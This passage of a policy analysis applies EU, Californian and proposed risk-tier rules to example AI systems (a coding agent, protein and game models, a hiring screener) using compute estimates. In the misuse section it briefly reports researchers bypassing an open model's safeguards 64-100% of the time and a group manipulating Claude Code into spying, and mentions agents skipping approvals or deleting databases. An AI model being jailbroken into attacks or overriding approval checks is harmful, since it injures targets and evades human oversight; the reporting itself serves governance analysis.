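The model's training compute is about 29 times the EU's indicator of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose AI model. It is less than a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and about 3% of the 10^26 threshold in California and South Korea. A 30% estimating error, the most the European Commission accepts, would not change any of these results. The developer could have trained a model of this size on 50 trillion tokens and stayed below 10^25.

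The European Commission counts code as text, so even a model that wrote only code would meet the indicator's other condition, on type of output.

Suppose the small firm's fine-tuning took 10^23 FLOP. That is enough to train on about 520 billion tokens and would cost roughly $140,000 on the same assumptions about H100 rental as before. It is only 3.5% of the original compute, and the firm would need almost ten times as much to reach the one-third share at which a modifier becomes a model provider.

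This result depends on whether the firm knows or can estimate the compute used to train the original model. If the base developer had kept its token count secret and the firm could not work it out, the Commission's fallback cutoff of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply. The same fine-tuning would use three times that much compute, so the small firm could face duties it would have avoided had the developer disclosed the count.

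The base model's licence can also make the firm a provider. This can happen if the base developer first released the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU. If the firm then brought the model into the EU inside a product, the European Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. The firm would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, even if it had done no fine-tuning.

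### The same sum for real coding models

*Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of lightweight coding agents, tested three open-weight coding models that can each run on a single H100-class chip. One of them, Qwen3-Coder-Next, has 80 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion for each token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The estimates below assume that every model, like the test case, was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

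| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | 32 billion | 32 billion | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Devstral-Small | 24 billion | 24 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion | 3 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 3 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

All four fall between the EU's two thresholds. Qwen3-Coder-Next would need more than 550 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so no plausible error in the assumed token count would put it in the systemic-risk tier.

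A modifier needs less compute to reach the one-third share if the original model is sparse. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Coder-Next with 10^23 FLOP would take 37% of the estimated compute used to train it originally, which would make the firm a provider. But 10^23 FLOP is enough to train the model on another 5.6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on the test case's 520 billion tokens would again take about 3.5% of the original compute.

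### If the base model learned from a larger one

Now suppose that the base developer distilled its model from a teacher, a larger model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The EU leaves the teacher's training out, so the base model stays at 2.9 × 10^24, plus the compute for any private text the teacher wrote for it. Aguirre's method includes the teacher:

10^26 + 2.9 × 10^24 + 10^23 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just above the highest limit Aguirre allows for his low-compute safe harbour, so the agent's makers would lose that protection from strict liability. The loss matters only if the agent has all three strong properties. Its risk tier would not change, because the total is far below the cap of 10^27 FLOP. But if the agent's teacher had been trained with 10^27 FLOP, the agent would be over the cap and could be illegal, even though it runs on one chip.

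Aguirre's count also reaches back recursively through any AI output used in training, stopping where a human has significantly changed the material. This rule would be hard to apply to a coding model, because programmers now publish a great deal of code that an AI wrote and a person edited. Someone would have to decide whether fixing two lines of a program is a significant change.

### What the open-source exemption leaves

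The EU exempts developers of open-source models from some duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. The base developer in the test case could use this exemption. It would then not have to write technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU would also not have to appoint a representative there.

The developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining, and must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission explains that publishing a model's parameters does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

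Downloadable parameters are not enough to qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines:

- the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence or a limit on the number of users would end the exemption;
- the developer may not charge for the model, although it may sell optional support;
- the developer must publish the model's architecture and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations;
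- the licence may forbid dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users.

The small firm would therefore know broadly what the base model can do, but it would have no right to see how the developer tested the model. If the firm's own fine-tuning passed the one-third share, the firm could claim the exemption only by releasing its version openly too.

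Neither of the remaining duties deals with what the model could do in the wrong hands.

### Writing software is not a listed use

The EU's list of high-risk uses does not include programming. The agent isn't part of a regulated product either, and none of the bans applies to ordinary software work. The firm has to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, which will usually be obvious. It may also have to mark the agent's output as machine-generated. That duty covers text. The Commission counts code as text when it classifies models, but it is unclear whether it would do so here.

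The agent can write high-risk software without being high-risk itself. If a programmer uses it to build an AI tool that scores loan applicants, the company that sells the tool is the provider of a high-risk system. The agent itself would be high-risk if the firm sold it to employers to rate their programmers, because monitoring workers is a listed use.

Critical infrastructure is the harder case, because Annex III lists safety components of utilities such as the water supply. Suppose a water company uses the agent to write a program that controls chlorine levels, and the company's engineers test and install it. The agent finishes its work before the program runs, so the agent is not a component of the plant. The program may be ordinary code that the AI Act does not cover.

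If the water company instead leaves the agent connected to the plant, so that it can rewrite the program whenever sensor readings drift, a mistake could poison people, so the agent would probably be a safety component. The firm would owe the high-risk duties if it had sold the agent for that job. If it had sold a general programming tool and clearly excluded such uses, the duties would pass to the water company.

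Recital 55 of the Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. An agent that only fixed security holes at the same plant would therefore stay outside the high-risk class, even if it needed the same access to the controls.

### Counting the strong properties

The agent has strong autonomy under both FLI's and Aguirre's definitions because it does many-step work unsupervised for hours. If the firm made it ask permission before every command, FLI's definition might no longer apply, but Aguirre's still would if users could easily turn the requests off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) lists permission-bypass settings, nicknamed "YOLO" modes, among the risk factors specific to coding assistants.

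Whether the agent is general is more debatable. The base model is general because, like GPT-4, it can attempt a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. The small firm could argue that its agent is narrow because it does one kind of work. But fine-tuning with 3.5% of the original compute is unlikely to have erased most of what the model had learned, and an agent that can write and run its own programs can also use them for other work, such as analysing a company's accounts or scanning a network for weak points.

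The answer on generality also affects the test for strong intelligence, which is harder for a general system to meet.

| View of the agent | Strong generality | Strong intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tool, below expert level | No | No | RT-1 |
| Programming tool, expert level | No | Yes | RT-2 |
| General system, not expert across a broad range | Yes | No | RT-2 |
| General system, expert across a broad range | Yes | Yes | RT-3 |

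FLI's examples make RT-1 hard to defend. FLI counts OpenAI's o3 as strongly intelligent, and small open models now beat o3 at some programming work. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a fine-tuned open model with 30 billion parameters that solved 63.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, and 71.2% with extra computation while running. The paper lists o3 at 58.4% with the same agent software. Fixing bugs is only part of an expert programmer's job, but FLI counts o3 as strongly intelligent even though it couldn't do the whole job either.

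Breadth is harder to show with one benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. FLI cited o3 in February 2025, so a good mid-sized model from late 2026 should be about as capable as o3 in many subjects. The agent meets all three conditions and belongs in RT-3 if officials use o3 as the standard, but RT-2 is more likely if they compare it with human specialists in each field.

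The choice between RT-2 and RT-3 would probably decide whether the firm could stay in business. The firm might get a risk assessment approved for RT-2, but it could not yet supply the formal proof that FLI requires for RT-3.

Fine-tuning also affects when duties begin. Under FLI's wording, the base model has no strong autonomy when its developer trains it, so it is in RT-2 at most. The small firm adds the autonomy later, and if it does so by fine-tuning, it has to register or get a plan approved first. If it only writes software around an unchanged model, it trains nothing, so the RT-3 requirement to get a plan approved before training would apply to nobody.

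### The agent on the user-role scale

The user-role scale by Feng and colleagues can be applied without settling the arguments about generality and intelligence. The agent is at L4 if it stops to ask permission for consequential steps, and at L5 if the user can only watch it and switch it off.

Liu and colleagues turn that scale into risk tiers for companies that want to assess their own agents. They place L1 and L2 in the low tier, L3 and L4 in the medium tier, and L5 in the high tier. They also score agents on twelve dimensions, including how much of an organisation a mistake could affect and whether anyone could undo it. A high score on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier, whatever its other scores.

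In their examples for coding assistants, Liu and colleagues place an agent that runs for more than 30 minutes and may skip approvals in the medium or high tier, and one connected to live production systems in the high tier. Giving the test-case agent access to a bank's live servers would therefore raise its risk in their framework, but would not add a strong property under FLI's scheme.

Their framework is voluntary, and they acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently. It can also be severe, rating their example of a simple autocomplete tool as medium risk, partly because the tool may see confidential source code.

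### What decides each result

| Rule | Result | Deciding fact | Main duty | Change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, by use | Transparency tier | Programming is not a listed use | Disclose the machine, possibly mark its output | Selling the agent to adjust a water plant's safety controls |
| EU, by compute: base developer | General-purpose model, no presumed systemic risk | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Copyright policy and training summary | A fee for commercial use would restore the documentation duties |
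| EU, by compute: small firm | Not a model provider | Fine-tuning used 3.5% of the original compute | None for the model | More than 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning |
| California, by compute | Outside the frontier tier | Less than 10^26 FLOP | None | More than 30 times the compute |
| FLI | RT-2 or RT-3 | Breadth of expert performance | Approved risk assessment or formal verification | Requiring a person to approve each step could lower the tier |
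| Aguirre | RT-2 or RT-3, with fault-based liability | Breadth for the tier, low compute for liability | Safety case | Distillation from a 10^26 FLOP teacher could bring strict liability in RT-3 |

### How far open models trail the frontier

The light duties under the EU and California rules matter more because the leading open models are only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. These gaps are measured from the public release of closed models, so they exclude any time a company kept its model private.

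Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in May 2026, but the result depends partly on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Estimates for hacking ability are similar:

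- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
- Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October 2026.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by a US government testing centre, found that this open model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

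The leading open models are much larger than the one in the test case. Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, or about 3 trillion parameters. If Epoch AI's finding about consumer hardware still holds, models that fit on one chip are up to a year behind the frontier.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, from start to finish by itself. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and by September the open-weight GLM-5.3 had a similar ability. If mid-sized models lag the frontier by a year, one would have this ability by about April 2027. Its training compute could still be around 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

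### Evidence of misuse

Safeguards on open models are weak so far. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but other testers have reported similar problems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI.

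A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability before release instead of training the model to refuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's parameters. But anyone with the parameters could try to restore the ability by fine-tuning the model on hacking material.

An open coding agent with weak safeguards is not necessarily a catastrophic risk. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can secure their systems with the same abilities attackers would use, and that anyone who has already fixed a flaw is safe from attacks that exploit it.

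In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users as an update, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. However, GLM-5.3 is a leading open model, and the test does not show that a 32-billion-parameter model could do the same.

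Coding agents built on closed models can also be misused. Liu and colleagues recount that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code into spying on about 30 targets in 2025, and that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. But the company that runs a closed model can watch for such activity and close the accounts involved, which nobody can do when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

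### Who could carry the duty

The base developer has the most influence before release. It chooses the training data and can test for dangerous abilities while it still holds the only copy. After release, it cannot see who is using the model or take it back. Current law makes little use of that influence for a model of this size. The EU requires only the copyright policy and the training summary, and California requires nothing.

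The small firm controls the agent's tools and permissions, so it can keep the agent in a sealed environment, log its actions and require approval before it touches a live system. A regulator can also find the firm, because it sells a product. In the AlienChat case, the Shanghai court likewise held the app's developers responsible for their own design choices rather than blaming the underlying model.

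These measures would prevent many accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. They would do little against a determined attacker, who could download the same base model and run it with other software. Heavy duties on the firm might push some users towards free tools without safeguards.

Users decide what the agent is for, and criminal law already applies to anyone who uses it to break into a computer, but offenders are hard to identify. Monitoring computing power would not help much, because the model can run on one chip, while the stricter hardware checks Aguirre proposes are for clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, which he converts to about 1,000 H100s. His liability rule exempts end users, but someone who downloads a model and assembles an agent at home is arguably its operator as well as its user.

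Companies that host models for download could also delay or refuse a release. But under the guidelines, the European Commission treats the developer that uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as the provider.

The agent builder is therefore best placed to prevent accidents, but of these companies only the base developer can test for catastrophic misuse before copies spread. To require such testing for this model, the EU would have to designate it as a systemic-risk model, on the ground that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A mid-sized model a year behind the frontier will usually lack their capabilities, even if it can do things that worried governments when the leading models first did them. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact, such as the number of businesses using it, and by the time that impact was large enough, many people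 would already have copies.

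## Classifying a superhuman protein or game system

The third test case pairs two narrow systems, a model that designs proteins and a program that plays board games. Only the protein model's output can do physical harm, yet most of the schemes treat the two systems alike, and some rank the game-playing program higher.

Several real systems can stand in for the protein and game systems. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, also designs new proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains that ESM3 learned each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, so a scientist can describe a function and get back a candidate protein. Among game systems, DeepMind's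 AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and MuZero learned several games without being told the rules.

### Training compute of narrow systems

AlphaFold took very little computation to train. Aguirre puts it at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total, which would be about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Other estimates for AlphaFold 2 are nearer 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the top models that learn from biological sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised ones.

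ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the published training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest, which they say was trained on 771 billion tokens. The figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. By the standard formula, one pass through the data would take the smallest model only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would have needed about 165 passes to reach the published total. The largest would have needed between two and three.

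| Model | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts protein shapes | 2 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 | Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4; other estimates |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | Designs proteins | 6.5 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 | Formula, for one pass or as many as the largest version |
| AlphaGo Zero | Plays Go | 1.6 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^23 | Published estimates |
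| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Published figure |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Models and generates DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Formula, for 9.3 trillion DNA letters |

The correction matters because the smallest ESM3 is the only version anyone can download. The two larger versions are available only through EvolutionaryScale's servers, which filter requests for safety. The downloadable version cannot be recalled, and training it took far less than 10^23 FLOP, the lowest threshold in any of the rules for new models.

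All of these models are far below the 10^26 compute threshold in California and South Korea. Even above that threshold, a chess program would fall outside California's SB 53, which covers only models designed for general use.

### The Commission's chess example

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give the example of a model trained only to play chess or video games, using 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the amount that normally indicates a general-purpose model, but the model does not meet the indicator because it cannot produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission adds that a model with such a narrow set of tasks is also not general-purpose.

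The board-game player is not a general-purpose model, however much compute is used to train it. The EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP applies only to general-purpose models, so a company could train a chess system with 10^26 FLOP without taking on any of the EU duties for those models.

AlphaFold is classified the same way. The guidelines give the example of a model that simulates weather or physical systems, and predicting how a protein folds is a similar task.

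ESM3 is harder to classify because of its range of tasks. It writes proteins as strings of letters, which are not language in the Commission's sense, as that is tied to communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning. But it can generate new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that would fold into a given structure, and label what a protein does. Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* even classifies ESM3 and Evo 2 as "general-purpose", the same category as the leading chatbots.

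The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, can be read either way on whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 has enough parameters. But Recital 99 gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as the typical case. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, because the Commission's guidelines resolve the ambiguity in favour of excluding it.

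### Whether officials could designate a protein model

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act sets out the criteria for designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model. The criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, so legislators evidently had models like ESM3 in mind.

However, both the annex and *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act refer to designating a *general-purpose* model. The power to designate does not apply to any other kind of model, however dangerous, so it covers neither a chess program nor AlphaFold.

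The Commission would first need to find that ESM3 is general-purpose, using the guidelines' exception for a model that misses the indicator but is unusually versatile. It could then designate the model if its capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. The annex makes this second step easier because, under it, officials consider the state of the art for each type of input and output, so they would compare ESM3 with other protein models rather than with GPT-6. The annex's test of market impact is less useful, because the Commission presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access, and few protein tools have that many customers.

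Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines that drop or loosen the language requirement. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission can rewrite them without new legislation. A provider would still have a good argument in court that "a wide range of distinct tasks" means more than several tasks within protein science. The Act could be amended to let officials designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, which would be slower but would remove that argument. The researchers also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, though this would not address misuse inside the EU.

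### The exclusion for scientific research

Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list protein design or game playing as a high-risk use, and Annex I does not include medicines among its regulated products. A chess app at most has to tell players that their opponent is a machine, which is usually obvious. The same program could become high-risk in a children's toy with a mechanical arm if it controlled the arm's safety and the toy needed an outside check before sale.

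A protein model may fall outside the Act, because Article 2(6) excludes AI that its makers develop and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that a university builds for its own laboratories clearly qualifies. A drug company's model is harder to classify, because the company's research is meant to lead to a product.

According to Inside Privacy's *EFPIA Issues Statement on Application of the AI Act*, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) argues that the exclusion covers AI tools for developing medicines because their only purpose is research and development. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that EFPIA also relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on an AI system before its release.

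Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the exclusion more narrowly. He writes about AI companies that use their own unreleased models, but his argument also applies to drug companies. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the AI goes on the market or into service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes developing a product and scaling up its manufacture. On this reading, a company that uses a protein model to find a drug it can sell is doing product-oriented research, and the Act applies once the model is in use.

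The comparison with chemicals is loose, and Pistillo mentions an alternative in EU data protection law, under which scientific research is interpreted broadly and includes applied and privately funded work. That interpretation would favour the drug companies.

Selling the model weakens the case for exclusion. Pistillo cites legal scholars who argue that a publicly released system no longer has research as its sole purpose. Under Recital 25, other AI systems also remain covered even if people use them for research. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 under both non-commercial and commercial licences, so the company could not easily claim the model exists only for science.

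For now, it makes little difference whether the exclusion applies. *EU AI Act* (Choi, Cowlishaw and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI for drug discovery does not directly affect anyone's health, safety or rights, because researchers use it to gain insights. Even without the exclusion, such a tool would be in the lowest class, and its provider would have few obligations beyond AI literacy for staff. The exclusion would matter if the Commission tried to designate a protein model, because a provider that had supplied the model only to research laboratories could argue that the Act doesn't apply to it.

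### Why a game player can outrank a protein model

The Future of Life Institute gives AlphaFold as its example of an RT-1 system. The protein-design model in the test case belongs in the same tier because it outperforms human experts, performs a fixed type of task and runs only when a scientist gives it a request.

FLI places MuZero in a higher tier, RT-2, because it lists the system as both general and intelligent. Aguirre also lists MuZero as general, alongside GPT-4, but he calls AlphaGo capable, narrow and very controllable. A Go program can therefore move up a tier if it can also learn other games.

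Aguirre worries about generality because it makes AI unpredictable. A chess program may find a move that no human expected, but it will only play chess. A general system can also surprise its makers by what it attempts. This concern is sensible for chatbots but weaker for MuZero, whose generality means that it can learn other games. The danger from a protein model is that it could do exactly what a malicious user asked, which has little to do with unpredictability.

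FLI's autonomy test could put game-playing systems in even higher tiers. A Go program can play a 200-move game with nobody checking the moves, which is literally a many-step task without human oversight. If that counted, AlphaGo Zero would be in RT-2 and MuZero in RT-3, and DeepMind would need a mathematical proof that MuZero would never resist being switched off. FLI presumably doesn't intend this, but its definition doesn't rule it out. Aguirre's definition refers to actions that are "real-world relevant", which probably excludes board games.

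Aguirre recognises that subject matter can make a narrow system dangerous. In a footnote, he writes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He does not say which tier, or how much a model must know about viruses to qualify. That would be hard to decide for ESM3. Its developers left viral proteins out of the open version's training data, so it is not a virology system as released, but somebody else could train it further on those proteins.

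The RT scheme is still stricter on the protein model than any of the laws. FLI would require the same safety audit for the protein model as for a chess program, while Aguirre's version would let officials demand a safety case only for the protein model.

### A lower compute line for biological data

The 2023 US executive order on AI set a separate compute threshold for biology. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, developers that used more than 10^23 operations to train a model primarily on biological sequences had to report to the federal government. Their reports had to cover cybersecurity, attempts to find dangerous behaviour and other risk management. The threshold for general models was a thousand times higher.

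The order's biological threshold was the only compute rule that regulated the protein system more strictly than the game system, in line with their relative danger. The largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models both exceed that threshold. AlphaGo Zero took a similar amount of compute to train, but its data consisted of Go games, so its developer had no obligations under the order.

The rule had weaknesses. The downloadable ESM3 would have been well below the threshold. Because the lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, a developer could also have avoided it by training one model on that data and a larger quantity of ordinary text.

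Compute may also be a poorer guide to ability in biology than in language. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, reports that biological models improve only modestly or inconsistently with scale, which experts suspect is because they lack data more than compute. A rule based on training data might then work better. Encouragingly, removing viral proteins from ESM3's training data noticeably reduced its performance on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them. But as the forum post points out, all life shares common ancestry, so a model might recover some of the missing ability from distantly related organisms.

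President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no later American rule has restored its biological threshold. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill all set a threshold of 10^26, with no lower one for biological data.

### The two systems side by side

| Rule | Protein-design model | Game player | Deciding fact | Change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, by use | Lowest class, or excluded as research | Lowest class | Neither use is listed | Putting the game player in a toy with a mechanical arm |
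| EU, by compute | Probably not general-purpose, so no model duties | Not general-purpose, so no model duties | Neither generates language | Training the protein model to write text as well |
| California, by compute | Outside the frontier tier | Outside the frontier tier | Less than 10^26 FLOP and no general use | Over 90 times the largest ESM3's compute, in a model for general use |
| 2023 US order, revoked | Reporting, for the largest ESM3 | None | Biological training data | Training a version below 10^23 FLOP |
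| FLI | RT-1: safety audit | RT-1, but RT-2 for MuZero: registration and approved risk assessment | Ability to learn other tasks | Counting a whole game as a many-step task |
| Aguirre | RT-1, with a possible safety case | The same tiers as under FLI | Generality, then risk and use | Specialising the protein model in viruses |

### How dangerous biological design models are

Researchers disagree about how much these models would help someone who wanted to cause harm. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Epoch AI's *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* describes a database that records developers' safeguards. A figure attributed to that database is that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models have any.

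Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base this judgement on the model's documentation, not on experiments.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that today's biological tools are very capable but unlikely to increase the risk of a real attack. They also find too few sound models of biological risk to support confident assessments. An attacker who designed something on a computer would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection. Qureshi and colleagues accept that these remain significant obstacles and that their own seven steps are a great simplification.

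How much a design tool raises the risk of an attack depends on how hard the other steps remain. Suppose an attacker must complete seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attempt succeeds about 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 70% at four of the steps increases this to 3%, almost four times as high. But if one of the other three steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the same help raises the total only to about 0.006%. The relative increase is the same, but the absolute risk is tiny. Design tools are therefore most worrying when used by people who already have laboratory skills and facilities. A rule that restricts who can use the strongest models would address that risk better than one based on parameter counts or FLOP.

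Users already reach ESM3's larger versions through a server that can refuse requests. Aguirre argues that once a model is open, regulators should assume someone will remove any safeguard that can be removed.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins, which only specialised models could do before.

EU law treats two models that can be used to design new proteins very differently. OpenAI's model is almost certainly in the systemic-risk tier, whose code of practice requires signatories to assess biological risks. EvolutionaryScale has no such duty for ESM3, which was built to design proteins.

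## Classifying a hiring screener

The fourth test case is software that ranks job applicants and can reject them before anyone reads their applications. The EU's use-based rules put it in the high-risk class, above the chat assistant and the coding agent. Compute-based rules do not cover it, and the autonomy-graded tiers place it at or near the bottom.

### The employment entries in Annex III

Annex III has two entries on employment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the first, on recruitment and selection, as covering targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. The second covers decisions about current workers, such as promotion and dismissal.

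The screener filters and evaluates candidates, so it falls under the first entry. The European Commission's draft guidelines use almost the same product as an example. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the guidelines list tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk and extend the employment entries to freelancers and platform workers. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that the classification stays the same even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

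The screener doesn't qualify for any of the exceptions in Article 6(3), because profiling rules out all of them and ranking applicants by suitability for a job profiles them by predicting their work performance. The vendor's best remaining argument, that the ranking only prepares for a recruiter's own reading, therefore fails even though preparatory tasks are one of the exceptions.

A tool that only copied dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form would probably qualify for an exception. A keyword filter that a recruiter wrote might not count as AI, because the Act's definition excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Such a filter can still discriminate. For example, one that rejects anyone with a two-year career gap will exclude many people who have been ill or raised children.

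The screener would be illegal if it inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, because the Commission interprets the ban on emotion recognition at work as covering recruitment.

### What vendor and employer must do, and when

The vendor must meet all the high-risk duties, from risk management to registration. For a screener, the hardest may be checking the data for bias. A vendor can't tell whether its software disadvantages disabled or Black applicants without data on disability and race, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the Act, permits its use where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The vendor must secure the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

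The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system in decisions about them. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

These high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, although some articles from 2026 still give the superseded date of 2 August 2026. The concession for systems already on the market ends when a system's design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether routinely retraining a screener on new hiring data counts as such a change.

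### Compute, and a screener made from a prompt

Suppose the vendor's ranking model has 400 million parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. The standard formula gives 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/200 of the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model. More training compute would not change its EU classification, because a model that outputs only scores is not general-purpose.

Now suppose a firm trains no model and instead writes a page of instructions telling a frontier assistant to score each CV out of 100. The model behind this screener took some 200,000 times as much computation to train, which puts it in the top compute tier in both the EU and California. Applicants gain little from that, because the upper-tier duties fall on the model's developer and the EU's code of practice for such models concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The firm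 has used no training compute, so it does not become a model provider.

A company that instructs a general assistant to screen job applicants probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it has given the assistant a high-risk use. An employer that writes the instructions for its own use could be in the same position, and would then need a conformity assessment even if it had written only a page of text. The case is less clear for a recruiter who pastes in one CV and asks for an opinion.

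The 2026 amendment strengthened the duty of the assistant's maker to help the new provider. The maker must now disclose known limitations and failure modes and allow access for testing, and authorities can fine it for refusing. But the duty does not apply if the maker has ruled out high-risk uses. Makers have good reason to do so, because it keeps the assistant itself out of the high-risk class, so the firms that most need help will often have no right to it.

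A firm that builds the developer's model into its own product is better placed, because Article 25(4) requires the model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The amended text gives suppliers no equivalent way to avoid this duty, though they can still refuse to sell.

### American rules on automated hiring

The United States has no federal statute on hiring software, but its discrimination laws apply to such software. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it to. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* how federal agencies withdrew from this field in 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring, and an executive order directed agencies to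 give disparate-impact cases low priority, though applicants can still sue.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement, SB 26-189, regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

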